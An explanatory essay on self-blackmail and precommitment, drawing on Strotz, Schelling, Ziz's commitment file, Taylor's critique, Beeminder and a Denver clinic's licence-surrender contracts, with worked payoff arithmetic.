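# Self-blackmail and precommitment: can a rational agent be coerced by its own threats?

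## Threats, commitments and preferences that change with time

Self-blackmail means arranging for one's later self to suffer a loss unless it does what one's earlier self wants. The name comes from an early post by the blogger Ziz. *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives*, a later commentary, recounts that Ziz kept a file of written commitments that would permanently lose its power after a single failure. A woman does something similar with money if she hands a friend $100 on Sunday and tells the friend to keep it unless she has gone to the gym by Friday. She is threatening herself, which raises the questions of who is threatening whom when only one person is involved, and why she would take seriously a threat she made up.

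Here "earlier self" means a person when she makes a commitment, and "later self" means the same person when the time comes to keep it. The terms do not assume that she is two people. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) argued in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that people behave as if two selves took turns in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two. He argued that people manage themselves with much the same tricks they use on others. A man who puts his alarm clock across the room, for example, is treating his later self as he might treat another person who was reluctant to get up.

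### Three ways to bind oneself

Precommitment means acting now to restrict one's later options or change their payoffs. A commitment device is any arrangement that carries out a precommitment, such as a deposit forfeited on failure. Strotz (1955) gave economists the standard form of the idea in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He described a person who keeps abandoning his own plans and learns to distrust his future behaviour. Such a person can bind himself irrevocably or arrange a penalty for his future self.

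Irrevocable binding takes an option away. Schelling, in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, listed methods such as throwing the car keys into the darkness, keeping no liquor in the house and ordering a hotel room without television. None of these is strictly a threat. The sailors who tie Odysseus to the mast make him unable to steer towards the Sirens, rather than warning him of what will happen if he does.

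A penalty leaves every option available but makes one of them less attractive. Strotz recognized this strategy in the familiar phrase "Give me a good kick if I don't do such and such". Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, mentions a more businesslike version, an agreement to forfeit money for a missed workout. Self-blackmail is also a penalty, because the later self can still stay on the sofa but now suffers a loss for doing so.

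A resolution alone changes neither a person's options nor their consequences. A woman who resolves on Sunday to go to the gym on Friday can still stay home when Friday comes, with no added penalty. Bermúdez raises two separate questions, whether it can be rational to stick to a resolution against one's present preferences and how people manage to do so. In practice, a resolution can be hard to distinguish from a penalty, since a person who announces her resolution to friends will lose some face if she breaks it.

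### When a threat is credible

A threat is a declaration that one will impose a loss on someone unless that person complies. Anyone can make a threat, but it is credible only if the threatener, once defied, would have reason to carry it out or no way to avoid doing so.

Game theorists check whether a threat is credible by backward induction. They start at the last move, work out what the person moving there would do, and then step back to the move before it. Suppose a man holds some embarrassing letters and demands 100 from the woman who wrote them. She moves first, and either pays or refuses. If she refuses, he either publishes the letters or does not. Publication would cost her 300, but it would also cost him 20 in legal trouble and gain him nothing once she has refused, so he would not publish. She can work this out too, so she is choosing between losing 100 and losing nothing, and she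 refuses.

The outcome in which she pays is still a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others. If he plans to publish unless she pays, she does better to pay 100 than to lose 300. If she pays, he loses nothing by planning to publish, because he never has to do it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Nash equilibrium requires optimal choices only along the path that play actually takes, so it can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. This test rules out many empty threats, including his.

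The blackmailer can make his threat credible by worsening his own position. Suppose that beforehand he stakes 50 with a third party, and loses it if she refuses and he fails to publish. If she refuses, he loses 20 by publishing and 50 by not publishing, so he would publish. She can foresee this, so she pays. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, based his account of negotiation on the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or else forfeit $5,000. At a price of $16,001, he would end up about $1,000 worse off than if he hadn't bought the house. A seller who knows of the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

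Schelling also saw that this commitment depends on the third party, since the seller can look for him and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

### Preferences that shift as the day approaches

The house buyer binds himself to influence the seller. A person whose plans involve no one else needs a different reason to bind herself, which is that she expects to want something else when the time comes to act.

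Expecting one's preferences to change does not always give one a reason to constrain one's later choices. Schelling's lectures illustrate this with a hotel room. Ordinarily, a traveller who knows that he will want to watch the late film makes sure that the room has a television. In the case that interested Schelling, the traveller knows the same thing and for that reason asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra for it. He wants to frustrate his later preferences rather than provide for them.

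Economists call the underlying pattern time inconsistency, in which people rank the same options differently as the moment of choice approaches, without any new information. In Bermúdez's example, many people who would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow would also wait 101 days for $11 rather than 100 days for $10. After 100 days, the second choice is the same as the first, so they would take the $10, though only the time left to wait has changed.

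Strotz worked out which ways of discounting the future make a person's plans change over time. The weight a person gives to a future pleasure may depend on the calendar date, as when champagne on September 26 counts for more because it is his birthday, or on how far off the date is. Only weights based on distance change as the day approaches, and this can change how the person ranks his options. Strotz proved that the only distance-based weighting that keeps plans stable is discounting at a constant rate, where each further day of delay cuts the value by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the plan made in 1956 stands.

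Present bias is the simplest departure from the rule. A present-biased person gives extra weight to what happens now, and the usual model represents this by multiplying the utility of everything later by a factor β below 1. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, defines it as the excessive weighting of the present relative to the future. Calling the weighting "excessive" assumes that the earlier self's preferences are the right ones, which is a separate question.

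### A task, a fine and some arithmetic

The example used throughout is a task that lowers a person's utility by 6 on the day she does it and raises it by 10 the day after. Her β is 0.5, and she does not discount the future in any other way.

On the evening before, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β halves both:

0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2

She wants the task done. On the day itself the cost has become present and counts in full, while the benefit is still a day off:

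−6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1

Skipping is worth 0, so she skips. She has learned nothing new overnight, and the task is no harder than she expected.

Suppose that, the evening before, she can attach a fine to skipping the task. If she would pay it immediately, it has to exceed 1, because doing the task is worth −1 to her on the day and skipping must be worse than that. If the fine is due the next day, it has to exceed 2, because β halves it too.

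| Fine for skipping | Doing the task, valued on the day | Skipping, valued on the day | What she does | Value on the evening before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | Skips | 0 |
| 0.8, at once | −1 | −0.8 | Skips and pays | −0.4 |
| 1.5, at once | −1 | −1.5 | Does the task | 2 |
| 1.5, next day | −1 | −0.75 | Skips and pays | −0.75 |
| 3, next day | −1 | −1.5 | Does the task | 2 |

A large enough fine costs her nothing because she never has to pay it, but one that is slightly too small leaves her worse off than no fine, since she skips anyway and loses the money as well. Setting up the arrangement may also cost something, and Bermúdez includes such a cost in his diagram of the standard self-control problem. Here she would pay up to 2 immediately for a fine that works.

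All this assumes that the day goes as she expected. If she wakes with a fever and the task now costs 12, even her earlier self would not have wanted it done, since 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1. An immediate fine of 3 would then only penalize her for being ill, and a fine of 8 would make her do the task with a fever. Strotz thought that such uncertainty, about both future tastes and future opportunities, explains why people do not precommit more often. People also pay to keep their options open.

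An agent with stable preferences and no new information has no use for the fine. If β is 1, the task is worth 4 both on the evening before and on the day, so she will do it without a fine. If the burden of doing it is 12 instead of 6, the task is worth −2 at both times, and a fine could only push her into something she rejected from the start. Steady discounting does not alter this. If each day of delay multiplies value by k, the task is worth −6 + 10k on the day and k × (−6 + 10k) on the evening before. The extra k shrinks the value but cannot change its sign, so she makes the same choice at both times. Strotz called this the harmony case and noted that precommitment never attracts such a person.

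That argument assumes that she cares only about what she does and what she gets. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same experimental reversals with dynamically consistent preferences, meaning that her earlier and later selves do not disagree. If resisting a cake is unpleasant, a person might well want it out of the house even though her ranking of outcomes never changes. So wanting to bind oneself does not prove time inconsistency. The agent in the running example does not find resisting unpleasant, and she wants a fine because of the switch from 2 to −1.

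### Who makes the last move

The payoffs in the table depend on somebody collecting the fine. Suppose nobody does, and she has only told herself that she will give the money away if she skips the task. The backward induction argument about the man with the letters then applies to her too. Once the day is over, giving the money away cannot undo her skipping the task, so she will keep the money unless she values the gift for its own sake. She can foresee this on the day, so she skips. She makes the threat the evening before, faces it on the day, and would have to carry it out afterwards, when she no longer has any reason to. A friend who holds the deposit takes that last decision away from her, as long as he refuses to return the money when she asks for it.

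There are five main views on what, if anything, can replace the friend who enforces the threat. The most straightforward is that nothing can, and that a threat against oneself works when a person, a contract or a mechanism outside one's control will enforce it. A second view is that the agent's own record can take the friend's place. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models people who remember their past motives imperfectly and so treat each lapse as a precedent, while Ainslie's *“Eyes open” self-control* derives self-enforcing contracts from people's predictions of their own behaviour. Sceptics hold that nobody can bind herself by will alone, because what is rational now depends only on present beliefs and desires, so a prudent person plans only what she expects to want to carry out. Defenders of resolute choice answer that a rational agent can carry out the plan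 she adopted without any threat, even where a fresh choice would go the other way. In updateless choice, the agent does what the best overall policy prescribes, judged from before she learned which situation she was in.

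## The commitment file and the case against blackmailing oneself

Rationalist bloggers were using threats against themselves before they debated whether anyone should. The rationalists are a loose online community, centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members try to improve their reasoning and decisions. In 2009 Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, tested on himself Ainslie's idea that a person can keep a firm rule because she expects one breach to lead to more. He called the exercise applied picoeconomics, after the name of Ainslie's theory of bargaining between a person's present and future selves.

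### An oath with days off

Alexander almost never opened a book after school and wanted to study for two hours a day. He wrote an oath to do so and defined studying in tedious detail, so that he could not watch television with a book in his lap and call it work. Then he swore the oath ceremonially, in the name of several fictional deities he respected. Nobody else would punish him for breaking it, but he told himself that success would give him a great method of self-improvement and that failure would doom him to a lifetime of laziness, exaggerating because he thought it helped.

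The oath also allowed exceptions. Alexander could skip studying in an emergency, such as a relative being in hospital, and could take five days off a month without a reason. He reasoned that he would eventually have to break an oath that had no exceptions, and that once he had, it would no longer be credible to him. The oath expired after a month so that he could redesign a bad one without breaking it.

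Suppose that on any given day he has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to study, regardless of his commitment, and that one bad day does not make another more likely. If he is allowed no days off, his chance of getting through a 30-day month is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. If he is allowed five, it is above 99 per cent. But a present-biased person will be tempted to use the days off early, when he could have studied, and may then have none left when he needs one.

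After a month Alexander reported that he had kept the oath exactly, whereas his earlier resolutions to study more had failed. He said the daily studying felt like turning up for work when the boss was expecting him. This is one person's account of one month, and although he had picked several parts of his life to improve, he publicly described only the studying. He recognized the problem of selective reporting and asked readers who wanted to try the method to tell him in advance, so that he could count the failures as well as the successes.

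One of those readers had tried many systems for changing his life, from prayer to web-blocking software. Each worked perfectly for a few days, or in rare cases a few months, and then stopped working for good. If this pattern is common, a good first month is weak evidence that the oath made the difference.

### Ziz's commitment file

Ziz published her essay "Self-Blackmail" some years before 2022, as the second post on her blog. She later became notorious for other reasons. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes her as the alleged leader of a cultlike group linked to six deaths. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) reports that she has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge and that prosecutors have not charged her over the deaths.

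Her commitment file was harsher than Alexander's oath. He could take a day off and start again with a new oath after a month, while she staked the whole file on every entry. She saw that her belief that one failure would end its power was a self-fulfilling prophecy. If she broke a commitment and then used the file successfully anyway, she would have proved that a single failure was survivable, and she would have no extra reason to keep the next commitment. (Whether such a threat can hold together is a question for game theory.)

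Ziz used the file to make herself do more work. She describes a split into a commander, the earlier self, who made the hard decisions in advance, and a commanded, the later self, who did the suffering. The commanded self took comfort in no longer having to choose wisely and in trusting that things would turn out well if she did the work in front of her. The arrangement lasted about half a year, until Ziz put too much on the file with too tight a deadline. From then on she had to make hard decisions all the time, and she thought her decisions got better as a result. Jessica Taylor, discussing the essay in *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* (2025), writes that Ziz is glad the technique failed in the end.

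The same failure occurs in the running example, where doing the task is worth −1 to the woman on the day and skipping it is worth 0. Suppose she has a file and on the day would give up 8.5 to avoid losing it. With one task in the file, she does the task. With eight, she still does them all, because she loses 8 by doing them and would lose 8.5 by losing the file. With nine, she would rather lose the file, and because a single breach destroys it, she has no reason to do any of the tasks and does none.

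Her earlier self has a strong incentive to keep moving towards that point. The evening before, when she doesn't yet have to do the work, each task looks like a gain of 2 and a threat that works does her no harm, so adding one more task to the file seems to have no downside.

### What the earlier self may not know

Ziz's argument against the technique does not depend on her file having broken. It would apply just as well to a file that worked.

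The usual defence of binding oneself is that present bias distorts the later self's judgement, while the earlier self judges more fairly from a distance. Ziz accepts that people discount hyperbolically (steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that), which produces the same kind of reversal as present bias, but she denies that this is the only reason people see different things at different times. Someone who plans from a distance also fails to feel everything that matters, and Ziz compares such a planner to a leader who gives all her orders from far away. The earlier self may be wiser than average, but she still acts on only some of the person's goals, and a threat that forces the later self to obey her keeps the person from acting on the rest.

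Her main example is her own time in graduate school. She was not motivated to do what her thesis advisor told her, and she put this down to akrasia, the philosophers' word for acting against one's own better judgement. Looking back, she thought her reluctance had been right. Her advisor was bad for her, and perhaps graduate school was too, but the plan looked fine from a distance, and she understood this only when the work became her immediate problem. A better commitment device would have kept her in a situation she had good reason to leave.

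A change to the running example shows why this is hard to detect from the outside. Suppose the woman has no present bias, so β is 1, but she underestimates the task. The evening before, she thinks it will cost her 6, so it seems to be worth 10 − 6 = 4 and she plans to do it. On the day, she discovers that it costs 11, so it is worth 10 − 11 = −1 and she skips it. An observer would see the same behavior as in the original example, where she also makes a plan in the evening and backs out the next day. An immediate fine of 1.5 would make her do the task in both cases. In the original case, the fine gets her something she valued at 2 the evening before, but here it leaves her worse off by 1. She may never find this out, because the fine succeeds in making her do the task.

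In Taylor's everyday version, a man resolves at New Year to exercise hard twice a week, usually without thinking about it for long. He cannot know in January how busy he will be in the autumn, and by the fourth week he is tired and telling himself that he ought to go because he said he would. *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* argues that this conflict is itself harmful, because he stops weighing the reasons against the commitment. They seem unvirtuous, so he pushes them away, and then he struggles to think about the problem at all. A graduate student who feels that she should finish her degree can get stuck in the same way.

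Taylor has often started a project with enthusiasm, lost motivation and eventually quit. At the time she could rarely say what was wrong with the project, but a year later she could easily explain why quitting had been a good idea. That fits Ziz's view that reluctance can contain knowledge a person cannot yet put into words. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that people who quit something have a motive to find reasons for quitting. Neither woman can say how her life would have gone if she had carried on.

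### "Practicing being blackmailed"

The essay's harshest criticism is of Beeminder, a service that takes its users' money when they miss their goals. Ziz considered it far better designed than her file, partly because users who fail can pay to start again. But she called it worse than a crutch, which weakens a person by sparing her exercise. Ziz argues that someone who sets her later self up to lose money is also "practicing being blackmailed", because she trains herself to suppress the ability to ask, in the moment, what she wants and how she could best get it with what she has.

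The first of the two claims is easier to believe. People get better at making decisions by making them, so a person who uses threats to settle most of her decisions may get worse at making them. How much worse should depend on how many she settles this way. A woman who fines herself for missing the gym still has to decide everything else that day, while Ziz was using the file to run her working life.

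The second claim is that giving in to one's own threats is a habit that gets stronger with use. This may be true, but Ziz offers only her own experience as evidence. She had used the file for half a year when it broke, and she thought her decisions improved afterwards. She would presumably have learned something in that time even without a file. She also doesn't show that people who obey their own threats become quicker to obey other people's, which is the danger the word "blackmail" suggests.

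Nate Soares, another rationalist writer, takes a different approach to self-coercion in his essay series *Replacing Guilt*. The series never mentions Beeminder, but Beeminder acknowledges that it seems to argue against the company's approach. Soares is partly concerned with what people do after missing a target. For example, someone who means to save half of a sandwich takes two bites of that half, then eats the rest because the plan has already failed. Soares suggests that people promise to let themselves do the right thing no matter how late it is. Someone who puts the rest of the sandwich away after those two bites a few times comes to believe that she can stop even then.

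This is nearly the opposite of the commitment file. Ziz made the first failure as final as she could because its finality kept her working, whereas Soares wants the first failure to change as little as possible. In the example with nine tasks, the woman with the file does none of them once she knows that it is lost, but someone who had learned Soares's habit might still do five or six. That person loses some of the deterrent, because the next lapse is less frightening if she knows she can always resume afterward.

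### Replies from people who use commitment devices

Daniel Reeves, one of Beeminder's founders, answered Ziz on the company's forum soon after he discovered her blog. He admired the file and thought her warnings about committing to the wrong things were important. But he disagreed about which self to trust, because he considered a person deciding in the face of immediate consequences to be a fundamentally compromised version of herself. He saw no reason to call it blackmail when someone arranges her future incentives or commits firmly to something she is certain she wants.

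Much then depends on how certain she is. Reeves pointed out that Beeminder limits the damage if she is wrong, because it commits users only for the coming week. They can change or drop a goal at any time, and the change takes effect seven days later.

That delay does more than Reeves claimed, because it can also help distinguish the two versions of the running example. On the morning of the task, the woman with present bias wants to skip it, because it is worth −1 to her that day. But she still values the same task next week at 2, so she doesn't want to cancel it. The woman who has just learned that the task costs 11 does want to cancel, because next week's task now looks as bad to her as today's. So a user who drops a goal with a week's notice is probably not giving in to a momentary temptation. However, the delay would not have rescued Ziz from graduate school while she believed her reluctance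 was akrasia, because she would have kept the goal and blamed herself for being reluctant.

Reeves more or less granted this. He wrote that some people who think they have a problem with willpower really have a problem with their goals. They are delighted to find this out, he wrote, and then horrified by tools like his, which could have hidden the problem from them. He suspected that only some people can make good decisions from a distance, so he and Ziz could both be right about the people they had in mind. He even wondered whether he had written a rebuttal at all.

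The argument came back in 2022, when a Beeminder user recommended the service to someone who rejected it as self-blackmail. The critic said that it degrades trust in one's future self, and that people should align their present and future selves without threats of punishment. Beeminder collected replies from its users, including one from a student whose exam was six days away. As recently as January, she could not grasp that she would fail if she did not study consistently, and by the time she could, it was far too late to fit in 135 hours of work. She had already done those hours because Beeminder would have charged her otherwise. Unlike Ziz in the graduate-school story, who could not see from a distance what was wrong with her plan, this student had a good plan whose value she could not see up close, on an ordinary day in January.

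Another user argued that anyone who calls Beeminder blackmail must say the same of parking tickets, library fines and school grades, and the student with the exam added employment and marriage contracts. The comparison shows that a penalty is not blackmail merely because somebody set it up to change behaviour, but it is less useful against Ziz's complaint. A library charges for late books because other readers want them, and an employer and an employee both benefit from their contract. When a woman fines herself, only she stands to gain, so the fine's value depends on whether her earlier self judged her interests correctly. Taylor makes a similar distinction. She thinks the case for enforcement is stronger between different people, as in a car rental, where a contract spares both sides the effort of working out how far to trust each other.

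Some of the users described themselves in terms similar to Ziz's. One wrote of giving his "higher" self more control over the self who has to do the work, and asked critics to picture the higher self as a loving guide with carrots and sticks. Ziz's commanded self had also taken comfort in a benevolent authority's plans while the file lasted.

Beeminder worried, reasonably, that it was in an echo chamber, since it had asked its own enthusiasts and most people whom the service had harmed or bored would probably have left. Its challenge to the critics was still fair. It asked them exactly what psychological harm comes from setting constraints for oneself, and how, other than through motivational speeches, people are supposed to reconcile their short-term and long-term selves.

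### Small commitments and large ones

Taylor's position lies between Ziz's and Reeves's. She agrees with Ziz that ambitious self-blackmail is imprudent, and she extends this to Beeminder. But she has used a light form of the technique herself. When taking addictive substances such as nicotine, she has sometimes committed to recording how much she used, though not to abstaining or even cutting down. The record was easy to keep up and let her notice when her consumption changed. *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* calls this a "satisficer" style, which aims for a good enough result, and contrasts it with Ziz's "maximizer" style of getting as much work as possible out of the file.

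The distinction matters because the technique depends on an unbroken record. If a commitment is so easy that she fails on only one day in a thousand, her chance of getting through 180 days without a breach is about 84 per cent. If she fails on one day in a hundred, which would still be impressive for demanding work, the chance is about 16 per cent, so Ziz did well to last half a year. Both figures assume that her failures are independent of each other.

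Light commitments also avoid most of the objection about missing information. Writing down a number takes almost the same effort on a busy day as on a quiet one, so the earlier self has little to get wrong. But light commitments achieve less. Taylor could see from her record how much nicotine she was using, but she still had to decide what to do about it.

A commenter on *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* said that people cannot really pressure themselves, that pretending they can causes serious problems over time, and that pressure works better when it comes from someone else, such as a parent. Another LessWrong user had used commitment services five times for tasks he was putting off, such as job applications, and had finished the task each time. He still avoided the services for long-term goals because he suspected that coercion strengthens the resistance of whatever part of him did not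 want to do the work.

### Investing instead of threatening

For larger aims, Taylor proposes an alternative that also partly meets Beeminder's challenge. A person who wants to do resistance training twice a week should start by imagining futures in which she does, rather than by vowing to do it, and ask what it would make sense to do today if she were heading for one of them. She might buy equipment for a home gym. That is a good purchase only if she will train regularly, so in buying it she is betting on her own behaviour, which is an odd sort of bet because she decides the outcome herself.

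Before she buys anything, she should ask whether she expects to keep the commitment once she has taken this step, and whether she would prefer the whole result, including the cost of the step, to what would happen otherwise. The investment is prudent if both answers are yes. Otherwise, she should reconsider the step or the commitment.

Suppose that in the running example, she buys equipment the evening before that lowers the burden of the task on the day from 6 to 4, with its price measured in the same units as everything else. On the day, the task is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, so she does it. From the evening before, doing it is worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3, minus the price.

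| Purchase the evening before | Doing the task, valued on the day | What she does | Value on the evening before, after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that lowers the burden to 4, price 2 | 1 | Does the task | 1 |
| The same equipment, price 5 | 1 | Does the task | −2 |
| A membership that leaves the burden at 6, price 2 | −1 | Skips | −2 |

Only the first purchase passes. The second gets the task done but costs more than it is worth, so it fails on the second question. The third fails on the first question, because she will stay at home even after paying for the membership. She should also allow for the chance that something stops her from training. If that chance is one in four, buying the equipment at a price of 2 brings a small net gain of 0.75 × 3 − 2 = 0.25. If it is more than one in three, the purchase is not worthwhile.

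One reader objected that all this was still blackmail. A gym membership or a home gym felt like a form of blackmail to him, since a person who has paid for either will feel bad about not using it. In her reply on *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives*, Taylor pointed out that her procedure counts a wasted gym as a cost to weigh before buying, not as a punishment meant to motivate.

She is right about the equipment in the first row. It makes doing the task more attractive without making it worse to skip, so it involves no threat. If the woman wakes up with a fever, a fine would penalize her for being ill, but with the equipment she can stay in bed and lose nothing further, because the money is already spent. Her later self remains free to act on what her earlier self did not know, and Ziz's main complaint about the file was that it didn't allow this.

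The membership in the third row, by contrast, has no effect on a person who considers only future consequences. If it gets someone to exercise, it does so because she would hate to have wasted the money, and that feeling acts as a penalty. Someone who buys a membership for that reason is mildly blackmailing herself. Taylor also notes that owning a gym may change how a woman sees herself, so that exercising comes to feel natural. That too could work as a mild threat if she would be ashamed to stop being someone who exercises, though Taylor advises against buying things for show.

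Some such investments also carry heavy penalties. Taylor suggests that two people who hope to live together for a long time could take out a shared mortgage instead of exchanging promises, and she accepts that the cost of parting would then be more material and financial than that of breaking a promise. Even if they bought the house only because they wanted to live in it, leaving a year later would still cost them money, probably more than most people would ever stake on Beeminder.

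The method also helps little when no purchase or preparation would make the task easier. A woman who keeps putting off her tax return may already have the form, a pen and a quiet room. If she asks herself honestly whether any further step would get her to fill it in, she will answer no, and under Taylor's test she should then reconsider the step or the commitment. If the tax return has the same payoffs as the original example, a fine of 1.5 would have got her to complete it.

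## Threats enforced from outside

A fine of 1.5 gets the tax return done only if somebody collects it. Strotz and Schelling both described such arrangements, and the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took up the idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On their view, the earlier self changes the facts that the later self will face but has no special authority over her. The later self responds to those facts as she would to any others.

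The view is hard to attack because it assumes little. If a friend is waiting to collect the fine, the woman in the running example does the task because skipping it would be worse. She doesn't have to feel bound by the previous evening's decision, or even remember why she made it. Drivers slow down for a speed camera for the same reason, whoever put it there.

Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) gives the example of smokers who carry no cigarettes, so that they have to face the embarrassment of asking for each one. He adds that the wayward side of a person can ruin the plan by taking control only occasionally. The arrangement therefore has to hold when the person would most like to undo it. Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) opens with Homer's solution, in which Circe tells Odysseus that if he begs his men to untie him, they must tie him with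 more rope.

### A letter to the licensing board

In the early 1980s, decades before Ziz's essay, a clinic in Denver offered doctors, nurses and dentists who abused drugs a treatment close to literal self-blackmail. Each patient wrote a letter in advance to the state licensing board, confessing to a relapse and surrendering their licence. The patient's psychiatrist kept the letter and would post it if a test found drugs. The clinic reported on 17 such patients, of whom five mainly used cocaine and nine used opioids.

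The contract specified in detail what would trigger the letter. In the first month the patient gave a urine sample every Monday, Wednesday and Friday while a member of staff watched. In the second month each of those days had a 67 per cent chance of being a testing day, and from the third month a 33 per cent chance, so the patient had to phone to find out. The laboratory analysed half of each sample and the clinic kept the other half. The psychiatrist would post the letter if both halves contained drugs. Requiring both protected the patient from a laboratory error. He would also post it if the patient missed a test, since otherwise someone who had relapsed could stay away. Even at the lowest rate of testing, the chance of at least one test in a week was 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent.

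The patients already risked losing their licences, but a doctor who had taken drugs hundreds of times and was still practising could tell himself that he would get away with it once more. The contract made it likely that the very next lapse would lose him his licence. Suppose the woman in the running example will lose 20 at some later date if she is caught skipping the task, and the chance of being caught is 5 per cent. On the day, the threat counts for 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5 with her, less than the 1 she gains by skipping. If the chance rises to 70 per cent, the same loss counts for 7, and she does the task.

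The clinic's standard contract had no clause that let the patient take the letter back. He could wait for the contract to expire, which at first often took three months, or he could move away. If he moved without arranging further treatment, the psychiatrist could tell the board that he had left early but would not send the surrender letter. The psychiatrist could also always decide not to send a letter, and once did so.

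The patient, a man of about 50, had been injecting meperidine, an opioid, and his hospital had suspended him. He signed a contract to get his privileges back, and within two weeks a test found the drug. He immediately entered a residential programme and argued that, since he was no longer practising, he was keeping to the spirit of the contract. The psychiatrist agreed not to send the letter. Two months later the man renewed the contract, but he relapsed just before he was due to restart work. For a few days he passed the tests by using a rubber bag and tube to deliver a false sample, even while someone watched. Then he crashed his car while intoxicated and pointedly failed to give a sample, and the psychiatrist posted the letter. After 13 apparently drug-free months, he regained his licence and signed another contract.

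The clinic collected 1,004 samples from patients under contract, and only 8 contained drugs. But it had no control group, and the psychiatrist who treated the patients also did the follow-up.

It is also debatable how far these patients were threatening themselves. Hospitals or boards had already restricted or suspended 12 of the 17, and many patients signed to get back to work. Schelling thought the most persuasive objection to legally binding vows was that people in authority will demand "voluntary" self-restriction in exchange for something they control. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a welfare recipient probation for fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. The Denver contracts were far milder and had a good purpose, since they also protected the public from intoxicated doctors. But a suspended surgeon who signs one is partly giving in to his hospital.

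### How Beeminder works

In *How To Do What You Want*, Reeves (blogging as dreeves, 2010) promised $1,000 to a reader who visited on or after 1 December and found the same article still at the top of the site. The post also introduced Beeminder, which he had designed to fix a problem with simple bets. Someone who bets that he will lose 20 pounds in a year may do nothing for ten months and then starve himself for two.

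Beeminder graphs a path towards the user's goal, and she pledges money to stay on it. If her data leaves the path for even one day, she loses the money, although she might easily have caught up later. Reeves thought this strictness essential. No single slice of pie decides what someone will weigh next year, so every slice seems worth eating. But when the user is close to the edge of the path, one slice tonight could cost her money tomorrow morning.

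She can still change anything more than a week away. Beeminder chose a week partly because of a study of online grocery shopping, in which people ordered more ice cream and fewer vegetables for the next day than for the following week. In the running example, a one-day delay would be enough, because β halves the value of everything after today. The grocery study suggests that one day is too short for real shoppers, but it compares only two delivery times, so it can't show whether seven days is the right delay or three would be enough.

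Schelling had suggested a similar rule for smokers in 1984. A smoker would have to announce each cigarette 24 hours ahead or owe $100 to a political candidate he despised. He could still smoke, but he could no longer decide on impulse that one cigarette would do no harm.

A Beeminder user who fails can pay and start again, which is the biggest difference from Ziz's file. Reeves and his co-blogger had once relied instead on an unbroken run of monthly posts, which kept them writing for three years until they missed the deadline at the end of one February. Beeminder compared the motivation in such a chain to a bubble that bursts at the first break. They replaced the chain with a schedule on a Beeminder graph and offered $800 to the first reader who caught them behind schedule.

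Suppose the woman with eight tasks in her file finds that one of them will cost her 12 instead of 6. That task is now worth −12 + 5 = −7 to her on the day, and the other seven are worth −1 each, so she would lose 14 by saving the file. She would give up only 8.5 to save it, so she drops all eight tasks. If each task instead carried its own immediate fine of 1.5, she would pay one fine and do the other seven. A therapist in the early 1970s used the same principle with a woman who abused amphetamines. The woman deposited ten signed cheques for $50 with him, and each time she used the drug he would send one to a political organisation she disliked. He sent only one, and two years later she had not used the drug again. A second lapse would still have cost her another $50.

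### Lying to the service

In her essay, Ziz argues that Beeminder is more like her file than it looks. Users can lie to it, so its threats work only as long as users believe they won't lie, and Ziz thought this belief was self-fulfilling, like her faith in the file.

How well the argument works depends on how bad lying would be for the woman. On the day, she can do the task, which is worth −1 to her, skip it and pay, or skip it and deceive the service. If she skips it, she will choose whichever of paying and lying is less bad for her.

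| How the service learns of a lapse | Immediate fine | Cost of deceiving it | Value of skipping | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports it | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Skips and lies |
| She reports it | 50 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Skips and lies |
| She reports it | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | Does the task |
| A device records it | 1.5 | 4 | −1.5 | Does the task |

Ziz is right about the first two rows. When the user supplies the data herself, a fine can't deter her by more than the cost of lying, and raising the fine from 1.5 to 50 adds no deterrence.

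In the third row, the fine works because she is reluctant to lie. She may fear that one lie would lead to others until the service was useless to her, a self-fulfilling belief that puts her in much the same position as Ziz with her file. Or she may simply hate lying, even to a company's website. On the last day of her last goal, she has no further use for the service, so the fear of ruining it no longer gives her a reason to be honest, but a dislike of lying still does. For a user who hates lying, the threat has a basis that Ziz's file lacked, though that basis is her character rather than Beeminder's power to charge her.

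The argument fails for the fourth row. If a running watch uploads the distance automatically, the user does not report it herself. She could fake a run by strapping the watch to a dog, but paying the fine would be easier. A human referee can have the same effect. dreeves bet on the date of a public blog post, which any reader could check, and named his co-blogger as arbitrator to settle any dispute.

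No method of checking is perfect, as the man in Denver with the rubber bag showed. He must have prepared his equipment in advance, so he was planning ahead in order to take drugs. This does not fit a pattern that Elster proposed and Schelling describes, in which usually only one of the rival selves plans ahead and sets traps for the other, while the other is absorbed in the present. Elster suggested that this difference might tell us which self is authentic. Reeves warned that a person's later self is just as smart as the earlier one.

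### An enforcer who wants to enforce

An outside enforcer also needs a reason to act. If a man doesn't repay a business loan, the lender will try to recover the money, but if he breaks a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody else loses anything. Schelling considered paying informers to report people who broke their vows, but he disliked making a private promise so much like criminal law.

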